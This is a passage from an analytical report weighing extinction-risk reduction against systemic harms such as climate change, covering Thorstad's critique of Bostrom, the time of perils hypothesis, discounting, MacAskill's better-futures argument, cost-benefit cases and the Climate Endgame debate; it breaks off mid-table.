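In Bostrom's example, a billion people live a hundred years each, so $v$ is a billion lives. If the risk is 1 in 6 in every century, cutting this century's risk by $10^{-8}$ is worth $10^{-8} \times 6v$, or 60 lives, compared with his 100 million. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad explains that Bostrom's figure is correct only for a cut in the total risk over the billion years. Humanity would need a risk below two in a million per century to have even a $10^{-8}$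 chance of lasting that long. That is about 100,000 times lower than many people who worry about extinction think the risk is now.

Thorstad also reworked the estimates in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which put the cost of saving a year of life at between 12.5 cents and $5 under one of its models. That calculation included only biological causes of extinction. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme also reduces biological risk in this century only, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad compares this with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Under the paper's other two models, the corrected cost is at least $35,000.

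Bostrom's argument is stronger if future centuries are more valuable than this one, but how much stronger depends on how fast the value grows. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.6v$ if the value of a century grows linearly, $6.6v$ if it grows with the square of the number of centuries, and about $109v$ if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth could happen if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad warns against relying on it, since demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference.

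Extinction still matters under his result. A gain of $0.1v$ is equivalent to ten years of life for everyone on Earth, which would justify a very large budget. But preventing extinction has to compete with other good causes on cost and effectiveness, because the size of the future is no longer enough to give it priority.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend Bostrom's conclusion, for people who believe the current risk is high, is the time of perils hypothesis. On this view extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Suppose the danger lasts only for this century, and afterwards the risk is $r_l$ per century. Surviving this century then secures a future worth $v/r_l$, including this century's value, so the programme is worth

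$$fr \times \frac{v}{r_l}$$

If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.1 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 10{,}000v$, or about $167v$. That is more than 1,600 times the gain under constant risk. Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk is also 1 in 10,000 per century, so this example assumes that humanity eventually eliminates practically every danger it creates.

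The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.6v$ | $0.9v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $16v$ | $8.3v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
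| 0.01% | $160v$ | $82v$ | $26.9v$ | $3.0v$ | $0.1v$ |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life will follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

### Systemic harms on the same scale

Thorstad did not apply his model to systemic harms, so the figures for them are this report's own. The comparison is between cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth and averting a systemic harm that would destroy 1% of the value of each century it affects. Humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving this century, so averting a 1% loss in this century alone is worth $0.01 \times \frac{5}{6}v$, or about $0.008v$. Averting a permanent 1% loss is worth 1% of the expected value of the whole future.

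| | Risk stays at 1 in 6 | Risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | $5v$ | about $8{,}333v$ |
| Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth | $0.1v$ | about $167v$ |
| Averting a 1% loss in this century only | about $0.008v$ | about $0.008v$ |
| Averting a permanent 1% loss | $0.05v$ | about $83v$ |

Preventing extinction is worth 12 times as much as averting the temporary harm if the risk stays constant, and 20,000 times as much if it falls. In both cases, it is worth only twice as much as averting the permanent harm. A vast future makes extinction and a permanent loss worse by the same factor. If the permanent harm were 2% instead of 1%, averting it would be as valuable as preventing extinction, however long or good the future turned out to be.

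The comparison therefore depends on how long the harm lasts. For example, a harm that destroyed 5% of the value of each century would match the extinction programme after about three centuries if the risk stayed at 1 in 6. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000, the harm would have to last about half a million years. Few systemic harms clearly last that long. Economies usually recover from a financial crisis within about a decade. An extinct species is gone for good, but nobody knows how much its loss would matter to people in the distant future.

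If people repaired a tenth of the remaining damage every century, the loss from a harm that began at 1% would total about $0.08v$ in the safer future, and preventing extinction would be worth about 2,000 times as much as preventing that harm. To justify giving systemic harms nearly equal weight in that case, people would have to show that the damage will last for a very long time or is much larger than 1%. They could also argue that it is much easier to prevent, because the table compares a partial cut in one danger with the complete removal of another and leaves out the cost of both.

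### Will the risk fall?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who is usually credited with the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity had become powerful before it became wise. Ord hopes it will acquire collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how it would reduce the risk so much. If the world united, a government that now protects 5% of humanity would have 20 times as many people to protect. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He infers that unity could make preventing extinction at most roughly 20 times as important to a large country, while reducing the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 divides it by more than 1,600. This comparison is loose, since a government that cared 20 times as much about a risk might reduce it by a factor of far more than 20, or hardly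 at all.

Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk at any time is

$$\delta_t = \delta \, \frac{C_t^{\epsilon}}{H_t^{\beta}}$$

where $C_t$ is the output of consumer goods, $H_t$ is the output of safety measures, and the other terms on the right are constants. If consumption doesn't increase risk much faster than safety measures reduce it, a society that divides its resources in the best way will eventually drive the risk towards zero.

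Most people who fear extinction, however, blame new technology, such as the means to engineer viruses, rather than consumption. Safety research can also create risks. Ord opposes developing the technology to deflect asteroids because it could also direct one towards the Earth. Thorstad doubts that governments would spend the best amount on safety, even if spending more would work, since each country would prefer the others to pay.

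Settling other planets might also lower the risk of extinction, because one disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. It would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that these make up only a tiny part of the risk. An engineered virus could travel between planets on a spacecraft. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but building them would take thousands of years, and if the time of perils lasted that long, humanity would probably go extinct first.

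Only a footnote in Thorstad's paper covers the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could manage all the other risks. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), had limited his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. In a comment on *Summary* (Harris, 2023), an outline of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thought it was wishful thinking to expect AI to end nearly all risk forever. If AI permanently halved a 20% risk, the expected value of the future would rise only from $4v$ to $9v$.

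Wei Dai, also commenting there, offered a more general reason for optimism. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every possible technology, it can build defences against all the known dangers without worrying about new ones. He guessed there was about a 20% chance of a threat with no affordable defence. His reasoning answers the objection that new technology will keep creating new risks, but only if humanity reaches that stage soon. Thorstad's table shows how much of the gain disappears if reaching it takes even a thousand years.

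None of these arguments establishes that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000, but even a small chance of such a fall changes the calculation. If that chance is 1%, and the risk otherwise stays at 1 in 6, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about $1.8v$, nearly 18 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity a very low probability of lasting a billion years.

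According to the same critique, people who are unsure about the level of risk should give more weight to the lower estimates. The Stern Review's assumed risk of 0.1% a year implies that humanity will last 1,000 years on average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that risk is at least ten times too high, which implies 10,000 years or more. If 1,000 and 10,000 years are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two annual risks would give only about 1,800.

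These points weaken Thorstad's conclusion, which depends on being almost sure that the danger won't pass. Some philosophers distrust any argument in which a small chance of a huge benefit outweighs everything else, but 1% is not an especially small chance. Uncertainty about the hypothesis doesn't change the 2 to 1 comparison with permanent harms, because a safer future would increase the value of both programmes by the same factor.

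### Discounting later lives

Thorstad's model, like Growiec and Prettner's model of impatience, discounts later benefits because people may not survive to enjoy them. Many economists also give a benefit less weight just because it comes later, which is called pure time preference.

Even a small rate of pure time preference greatly changes the result. Discounting each later century at 0.1% a year lowers the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth in the safer future from $167v$ to about $0.17v$. At 1% a year, the gain is about $0.026v$, and nearly the same if the risk stays at 1 in 6. At that rate, cutting the risk is worth about three times as much as averting the temporary 1% harm, whether or not the danger passes. It is still worth twice as much as averting the permanent harm, because discounting reduces both in the same proportion.

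Many philosophers reject pure time preference because they can't see why the date of someone's suffering should affect how much it matters. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts for more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years. Governments nevertheless use rates of several per cent to assess ordinary projects, partly because money they invest elsewhere would also grow. Thorstad suggests that resisting the astronomical argument may not require pure time preference, since a high enough extinction risk already greatly reduces the expected value of the distant future.

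### Counting only some people

Views about which people count can change the comparison even more than discounting. If only people alive today count, the length of the future doesn't matter. If all of this century's value is treated as theirs, cutting the extinction risk by a tenth is worth at most $\frac{1}{60}v$, or about $0.017v$, and averting the 1% loss in this century is worth $0.008v$, a ratio of 2 to 1 in favor of extinction prevention. Both figures are too high, because many people who will live this century are not yet born, but the ratio stays the same if the two harms would strike at similar times.

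Others think that future people count if they will exist, but that it isn't bad if people never come into existence. On this view, extinction harms only the people it kills, while a permanent systemic harm would make life worse for every later generation. Preventing extinction is still worth at most $0.017v$, while averting the permanent 1% loss is worth $0.05v$ if the risk of extinction stays constant and about $83v$ if it falls. The systemic harm therefore matters more, by 3 to 1 in the first case and 5,000 to 1 in the second.

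This is the strongest philosophical reason to put some systemic harms first, but Parfit described a problem with it. A policy large enough to prevent the harm would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations completely different people would exist. The people who lived with the harm would never have existed without it, so it is hard to say it made them worse off. Those who hold this view have to say that what matters is how well life goes for whoever exists, even if nobody in particular is worse off. They must also explain why creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good, unless they accept that creating miserable lives isn't bad either.

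Bostrom's argument also depends on future lives being good on the whole. If they contained more suffering than happiness, $v$ would be negative and a longer future would make the total worse. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value and expects that medicine and technology could make future lives much better.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Anything a government does now could accidentally change the risk of extinction. Bostrom argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, which could be good or bad, than for the lives themselves. In the safer future, a change of less than one in a million in this century's extinction risk would outweigh the whole benefit of averting the temporary 1% harm. If the risk stays at 1 in 6, the change would have to be about 0.14 percentage points.

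Nobody can predict to within one in a million how better schools or cleaner rivers would affect extinction risk. Some people therefore prefer to work directly on preventing extinction, where at least the intended effect is clear, though direct work can also go wrong, as Ord worries asteroid deflection could. A treaty that slowed one dangerous technology might push researchers towards another. If people respond to this uncertainty by ignoring all effects after this century, preventing extinction leads by 2 to 1, the same ratio as when only people alive today count.

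### Securing the future or improving it

Philosophers who accept that the distant future matters most don't all agree that extinction should come first. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving the future may matter as much as securing it. He thinks humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future it gets will probably be less than 10% as good as the best it could achieve.

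With those figures, eliminating the risk would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best, a gain of 2%. Making the future as good as possible, if humanity survives, would add 90% of the best future's value with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times larger. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would be as good as eliminating the risk.

The supplement to his essay, *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), expresses this as a product:

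$$\text{expected value} \approx S \times F$$

Here $S$ is the probability of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, and $F$ is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. In Thorstad's model, a 1% fall in $F$ lowers the overall expected value by as much as a 1% fall in $S$, however large the future is, so extinction and permanent harms stay in the same proportion.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world in which someone has only just prevented extinction is probably badly run in other ways. In their example, half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. The other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in a badly run world, so the future they save is worth 1.9% of the best on average, compared with 10% across all worlds. They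 admit that the opposite could also be true, because some things, such as more powerful computing, might make both disasters and very good futures more likely.

The figure of 36 measures how much room there is to improve the future, not how much anyone can actually improve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his own view, and claims only that the two aims have roughly similar priority. The figure also depends on his choice of the best achievable future. The supplement sets this at the 99.99th percentile of what someone thinks possible, so almost any realistic future will score badly.

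The argument supports work on present systemic harms less than it first appears to. MacAskill wants people to prevent extreme concentrations of power, give advanced AI good values, and decide fairly who controls resources in space. Reducing poverty or pollution would count in the same way only if it had a lasting effect on the future. Even for people who think survival is only half the problem, the case for treating a systemic harm as seriously as extinction depends on how long the harm would last.

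### A case that doesn't need the distant future

Shulman and Thornley want governments to avoid the astronomical argument. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, they say, that could justify cutting pensions, medical care and arts spending for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would never accept this, so Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending on risk reduction using the cost-benefit tests that governments already use.

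Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of American programmes that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new viruses, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these programmes to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so with 330 million Americans the programmes would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

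The Department of Transportation values a life at between $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety rules. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves

$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and that alone is more than the cost. They consider these estimates better: a cut of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. With them, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

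The weak point is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they can't fully defend it in the space they have, and they support it mainly by saying it is a low bar. If only living Americans are counted, the programmes would break even at a cut of about 0.08 percentage points, which leaves little room for error on the cautious assumptions. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, a cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable. But the 1.85% comes from Ord's judgements. If that estimate were ten times too high, the programmes would have to remove more than half of the risk to achieve the same cut, which would be hard to believe.

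Part of their case depends much less on these guesses. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe happen about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes would cost. About 94% of the money in their list of costs would go on pandemics, so most of the budget might pay for itself by preventing another COVID-19, whatever the risk of extinction is. The size of the reduction is still a guess, but officials can check how often pandemics happen and what they cost.

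This is a case for spending more to prevent catastrophes, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction should take priority over reducing systemic harms. Many measures against air pollution or soil loss might pass the same cost-benefit test. If the budget can't cover every programme that passes, the government has to compare how much each one achieves per dollar.

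## Collapse, climate change and the case for weighing systemic harms equally

A cost-benefit comparison treats extinction risks and systemic harms as separate items competing for one budget. Several researchers who study global catastrophes think this is a mistake, because a shock that a healthy society would survive could destroy a weakened one. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) made an early version of this argument, using "boring apocalypse" to mean a slow decline with many causes, none of which looks deadly by itself. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the methods of the best-known writers on extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) explained how the global system can turn a small shock into a much larger disaster.

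None of these authors offers a rule for dividing money between the two kinds of threat. People who cite them to support "equal weight" may mean any of three things by that, and each needs different evidence.

### Three meanings of equal weight

Some people give systemic harms the same weight as extinction risks because they think these harms could lead to extinction. They can agree that extinction is the worst possible outcome and still disagree about what is likely to cause it. If direct causes such as an engineered virus carry a 1% chance of extinction this century, systemic harms would have to add about another percentage point to deserve equal weight on these grounds. Judging whether they do requires estimating how likely a global collapse is, and then how likely the survivors are to die out.

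Others mean that systemic harms are as bad as extinction in themselves. This assumes the harms are very large or very long-lasting, since no other loss comes close to extinction if future lives count. The claim is easier to defend for someone who doesn't count people who never come to exist, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite. She objects to extinction because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, so on her view a harm that ruined billions of lives over several generations could be as bad.

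The last meaning is that systemic harms are better evidenced and easier to reduce. Someone can believe this and still accept that extinction has the larger expected loss. If the expected loss from a systemic harm is a tenth as large, but each dollar reduces it by ten times as large a share, the two deserve equal funding. Good evidence about a harm doesn't show that it is easy to reduce. Scientists measure carbon dioxide in the air very precisely, for example, but its concentration keeps rising.

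### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The main idea behind the systemic view comes from the study of ordinary disasters. Specialists in that field distinguish the event that does the damage from the weaknesses that make the damage worse. Liu and colleagues apply the same distinction to extinction:

$$\text{existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

A hazard is a source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes people or institutions likely to be harmed by it, such as weak buildings. Exposure is their contact with the hazard, such as living in a city on a fault line. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard without exposure, so it poses no risk to anyone.

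An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A city of a million people has a 1% chance of a major earthquake each year. Half the population lives where the shaking would be severe, and a tenth of those people would die. The expected loss is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.1$ of the population, or 500 deaths a year. Nobody can make earthquakes rarer, but strengthening buildings or moving half the exposed people elsewhere could each halve the expected deaths.

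Liu and colleagues think research on extinction has concentrated on hazards and largely neglected vulnerability and exposure. They sort vulnerabilities by how far people are responsible for them. Humans will always need food and air, but they could build a warning system for supervolcanoes and haven't. Other vulnerabilities come from careless action, such as relying on a few staple crops that one disease could wipe out. Governments create some deliberately. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning of attack to deter enemies, although the warning systems can fail.

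The formula helps organise the problem, but nobody can put reliable numbers into it for the whole world. It also has exceptions, as its authors accept. If a collider shifted empty space into a more stable state, strong institutions would make no difference. The formula is most useful for pandemics, wars and famines, where the number of deaths depends heavily on how societies cope.

Cremer and Kemp, like Kemp and colleagues, add response as a fourth part of risk, because people's reactions to a disaster can make it worse. When food prices jump, for example, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes world prices up further.

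### From an ordinary shock to a global catastrophe

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the global system as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back. A large enough push, or a smaller one in a shallower valley, sends it over the edge into another valley, which may be much worse. They call feedback *stabilising* when it returns the ball to where it was and *destabilising* when it carries the ball further away.

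The food supply shows how these steps could follow one another. Stress builds slowly. Farmers worldwide have come to depend on a small number of grain species, and a few countries and companies dominate production. This raises output in normal years but leaves fewer alternatives if something goes wrong. Most people also depend on industrial fertiliser and machinery, which in turn depend on fuel, factories and shipping.

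Then a shock arrives, such as a drought in several grain-growing regions at once. Climate change makes this more likely. According to a study cited by Kemp and colleagues, the chance of production losses above 10% in the top four maize regions rises from 7% a year at 2 °C of warming to 86% a year at 4 °C.

Feedback determines how far the damage spreads. Trade makes up the shortfall and prices settle if other regions have grain to sell. But if exporters stop selling abroad, importers panic and buy more than they need, and the shortage spreads to places that had good harvests. Hunger can also bring down governments, and if war follows, the country grows and ships less food, which makes the shortage worse.

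At this point a competent response, such as releasing stored grain or keeping ports open, could still stop the process. But the response may fail because governments don't trust each other, because false information spreads faster than warnings, or because nobody is responsible for the whole system. If it fails badly enough, the world may no longer be able to feed most people, which is roughly how Arnscheidt and colleagues define global collapse.

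Collapse would also activate what they call latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. For example, one proposal would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would have to be replaced continually. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights for long enough, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly, when survivors were least able to cope with it.

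Each step is plausible, and several have happened separately. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. But the canal reopened after six days and trade recovered, so the case shows both how a small shock can grow and how systems can recover from one. No ordinary shock in modern times has gone through the whole sequence to a global collapse.

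Arnscheidt and colleagues think the danger has been growing because the world has become more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. They borrow a comparison with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. A connected world should therefore have fewer small disasters and a greater chance of a very large one.

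This makes the theory hard to test. Famines have killed far fewer people since the 1970s than they did in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because food can be transported. An optimist will take that as evidence that the system has become safer, but someone who accepts the ladder comparison would have predicted the same record. Only the frequency of very large failures could distinguish the two views, and there have been too few of them to estimate it.

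### The objection to ranking hazards

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in the work of Bostrom, Ord and others. It combines the hope that technology will let humans become something better, the belief that more happy lives make the universe better, and the conclusion that the distant future matters most. They argue that few people hold all three views, yet these views determine what counts as an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as one. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

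Cremer and Kemp's other main objection is to taking hazards one at a time and asking whether each could kill everyone. They say that a field searching for "the one hazard to kill them all" will end up writing science fiction. They argue that this method favours artificial intelligence over climate change because people can imagine the rest of the story of how a machine might kill everyone, while data limit what anyone can say about the climate. They would instead ask how much a given process raises the total chance of extinction, including by making societies more vulnerable to other threats.

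Ord's framework partly allows for this. He distinguishes direct risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one, and he accepts spending some money on the latter. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to separate the two. That is a fair point, but it doesn't follow that direct risks and risk factors are equally dangerous, because a process whose effect on extinction risk is unknown could have a large effect or almost none.

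Their complaint about speculation has a similar limit. Ord himself called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative" in 2020, and the evidence has changed a lot since then. A new danger always has less data behind it than an old one, so a rule that favoured well-evidenced risks would systematically delay action on new ones. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold, which would exclude purely fictional threats without requiring a track record. People would disagree about how strict to make it.

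### Climate change as a test

Climate change is the best case for testing these arguments because it is already under way, it affects food, health and politics at once, and few researchers expect it to kill everyone directly. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues asked whether it could lead to global collapse or even extinction. They didn't estimate the probability, but they concluded that the question was "dangerously underexplored" and proposed a research programme.

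They based this on several surveys of the scientific literature. Computer searches of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, found that they covered warming of 3 °C or more less than its likelihood deserved. The reports had also shifted over time towards studying warming of 2 °C and below. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 of them, or 9%, included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports was on catastrophic climate change.

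The paper gives two reasons for the gap. Governments had agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2 °C, so scientists studied what would happen near that target. Many climate scientists also prefer to be cautious, to avoid being accused of alarmism.

*Climate Endgame* combines two arguments usually made on opposite sides of this debate. It calls for more attention to how systemic harms spread, and it also argues that the worst cases are neglected. A year earlier, its lead author, Luke Kemp, had objected to the priority given to speculative hazards. The two positions are compatible if worst-case warming is plausible enough to warrant attention and some other scenarios aren't, but someone worried about engineered viruses could use much of the same reasoning.

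#### Routes to collapse

Kemp and colleagues expect famine, extreme weather, war and diseases spread by animals such as mosquitoes to cause most of the deaths in a climate catastrophe. These threats could reinforce one another. For example, a cyclone might destroy a region's power lines just before a deadly heatwave. Climate change could also weaken humanity's ability to recover from an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war.

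About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In the scenario they chose, that number rises to about 2 billion by 2070, and many of the affected places have unstable governments today. This is a bad case, with both high emissions and fast population growth.

They also point out that climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and in each of the five great mass extinctions. They advise care with these comparisons, because a modern country can import food when its harvest fails, which ancient societies often couldn't do. But modern trade networks have weaknesses too, especially where a few hubs connect everyone else.

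#### The critics

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that science already paid too much attention to extreme scenarios. The two highest-emission scenarios, which they consider implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in the impacts sections of recent IPCC reports. The scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people, which they also consider implausible, assumes a world that has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100.

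Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of emissions scenarios by name, while the surveys in *Climate Endgame* counted mentions of temperatures and of extreme consequences. Research can use too many extreme scenarios and still neglect catastrophe, because a scientist can use a high-emission scenario to predict crop yields without asking whether a failed harvest would start a war.

Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high scenario would warm the world by 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100. Published estimates of the economic damage from that much warming range from about 2% to 15% of world output. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. Losing 15% of a doubled income would still leave people 70% richer than they are now, which doesn't look like collapse.

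*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answers that the economic models behind such estimates have well-known flaws. *Climate Endgame* had already noted that models of this kind leave out mass deaths and cascading failures. If so, they can't rule out a collapse, because they don't simulate one. The range that Burgess and colleagues consider plausible also includes 3 °C, the threshold for extreme climate change in *Climate Endgame*.

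The reply also argued that catastrophe doesn't require very high warming. It listed five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

This calculation is weaker than it looks because it counts a failure at any single layer as a global catastrophe. Emissions could turn out very high while societies cope well. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, and they were independent, the chance would be $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion. Kemp and colleagues present dependence between the layers as strengthening their argument. But with a 1% risk at each layer, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 5%, and it would fall to 1% if the layers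 always failed together. In that case, the chance that all five fail would rise from 1 in 10 billion to 1%, so dependence matters enormously if a catastrophe requires several failures. The probability depends on which combinations of failures are enough, and the reply doesn't specify these.

Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, with up to 100 million coerced abortions. Cremer and Kemp had made a similar charge against Bostrom, who has argued that preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone. The reply was that research on extreme dangers need not lead to repression, since models of nuclear winter had helped the disarmament movement.

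Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Varga (*From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, 2022) agreed that the research was needed but feared it might make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting. *Climate Endgame* had described the evidence on hopeful and fearful messages as mixed, even across reviews that combine many studies.

Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters, objected that the paper used ideas such as tipping points uncritically and engaged too little with older research. Kemp, Xu and colleagues responded in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) that scholars had studied extreme events and the fall of societies for centuries, but few had considered human extinction as an outcome.

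#### How much warming is likely

*Climate Endgame* (2022) gave a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100 on the path the world was then following. Projections have since fallen a little. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, and that countries' pledges, if kept, would limit it to between 2.3 and 2.5 °C. Its estimates a year earlier were 3.1 °C and 2.6 to 2.8 °C respectively, though part of the fall came from changes in method.

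A central estimate of 2.8 °C leaves a substantial chance of passing 3 °C, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that climate models with a weak response failed to reproduce satellite measurements of how fast the Earth has been gaining heat since 2001. This makes the mildest outcomes less likely, but it is only weak evidence about the probability of 5 or 6 °C. Falling emissions projections lower expected warming, but a stronger climate response raises it, so the risk of extreme warming may not have fallen as much as the central estimate has.

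#### What the test shows about each meaning

Climate change supports the claim that there is better evidence for systemic harms than for extinction risks, at least for moderate warming. Scientists can measure the temperature and count deaths in heatwaves, and they know which gases to cut. The evidence is much poorer for the extreme outcomes that might threaten the species. Anyone who gives climate change equal weight because it could cause extinction is relying on its least studied outcomes, and so cannot also claim the advantage of better evidence.

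The best argument for treating climate change as comparable in itself to extinction risks is that some of its effects would last so long. Kemp and colleagues cite models in which about 2 °C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which wouldn't return to its present form even if temperatures did. The higher seas would last far longer than any financial crisis or war, but they wouldn't necessarily make people permanently worse off. Abandoning some coastal cities would be extremely hard on the generations that did it, but their descendants might live just as well further inland.

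### Would the survivors recover?

People who put extinction first often accept that a global collapse is possible but doubt that it would be permanent. Bostrom described the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them had changed humanity's long-term prospects. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two hundred years.

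Ord argues in *The Precipice* that survivors could rebuild even if civilisation fell everywhere. Isolated peoples have founded civilisations independently at least seven times, starting with far less than modern survivors would have. Most disasters would leave behind domesticated plants and animals, and reusing iron from old railings is easier than smelting it from ore.

The population could also recover fairly quickly. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people and the survivors' numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to its present size in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, which is still faster than it grew over most of history, recovery would take about 4,600 years. Both periods are short compared with the 300,000 years humans have existed.

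The historical evidence has a serious weakness, because every past collapse was local. Europeans after the Black Death could still trade with their neighbours and learn from them. Liu and colleagues point out that civilisations that used to be separate have now merged into one. If that one failed, nobody outside it could help. Past recoveries were also uneven. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people in the second century and didn't reach that number again until the twentieth.

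Arnscheidt and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Cheap energy helped to drive the Industrial Revolution, and people have already burned most of the easy-to-reach fossil fuel. Ord thinks abandoned mines would make coal easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century. But deep mines flood when the pumps stop, so access to coal would depend largely on what was left in open pits. Survivors might also not know the simpler methods that modern industry replaced.

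A small population could die out before it rebuilt. Animal populations need a minimum size to sustain themselves, and Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this size often depends on cooperation as well as genetics. A few thousand people might be genetically varied enough to survive but too few to farm, defend themselves and teach their children. Arnscheidt and colleagues still think extinction would be hard to bring about.

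The length of the recovery matters because a longer one would expose the survivors to other dangers for longer. Suppose they have a 1% chance of dying out in each century. The total risk is about 4.5% over 460 years, but about 37% over 4,600 years. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the total over 4,600 years is only about 4.5%. Nobody knows which risk per century is closer for a world with a damaged climate and no modern medicine or food storage.

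The existential risk from collapse is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it becomes permanent, whether through extinction or a failure to rebuild. The table gives invented values.

| Chance of global collapse this century | If 1% of collapses are permanent | If 10% are | If 50% are |
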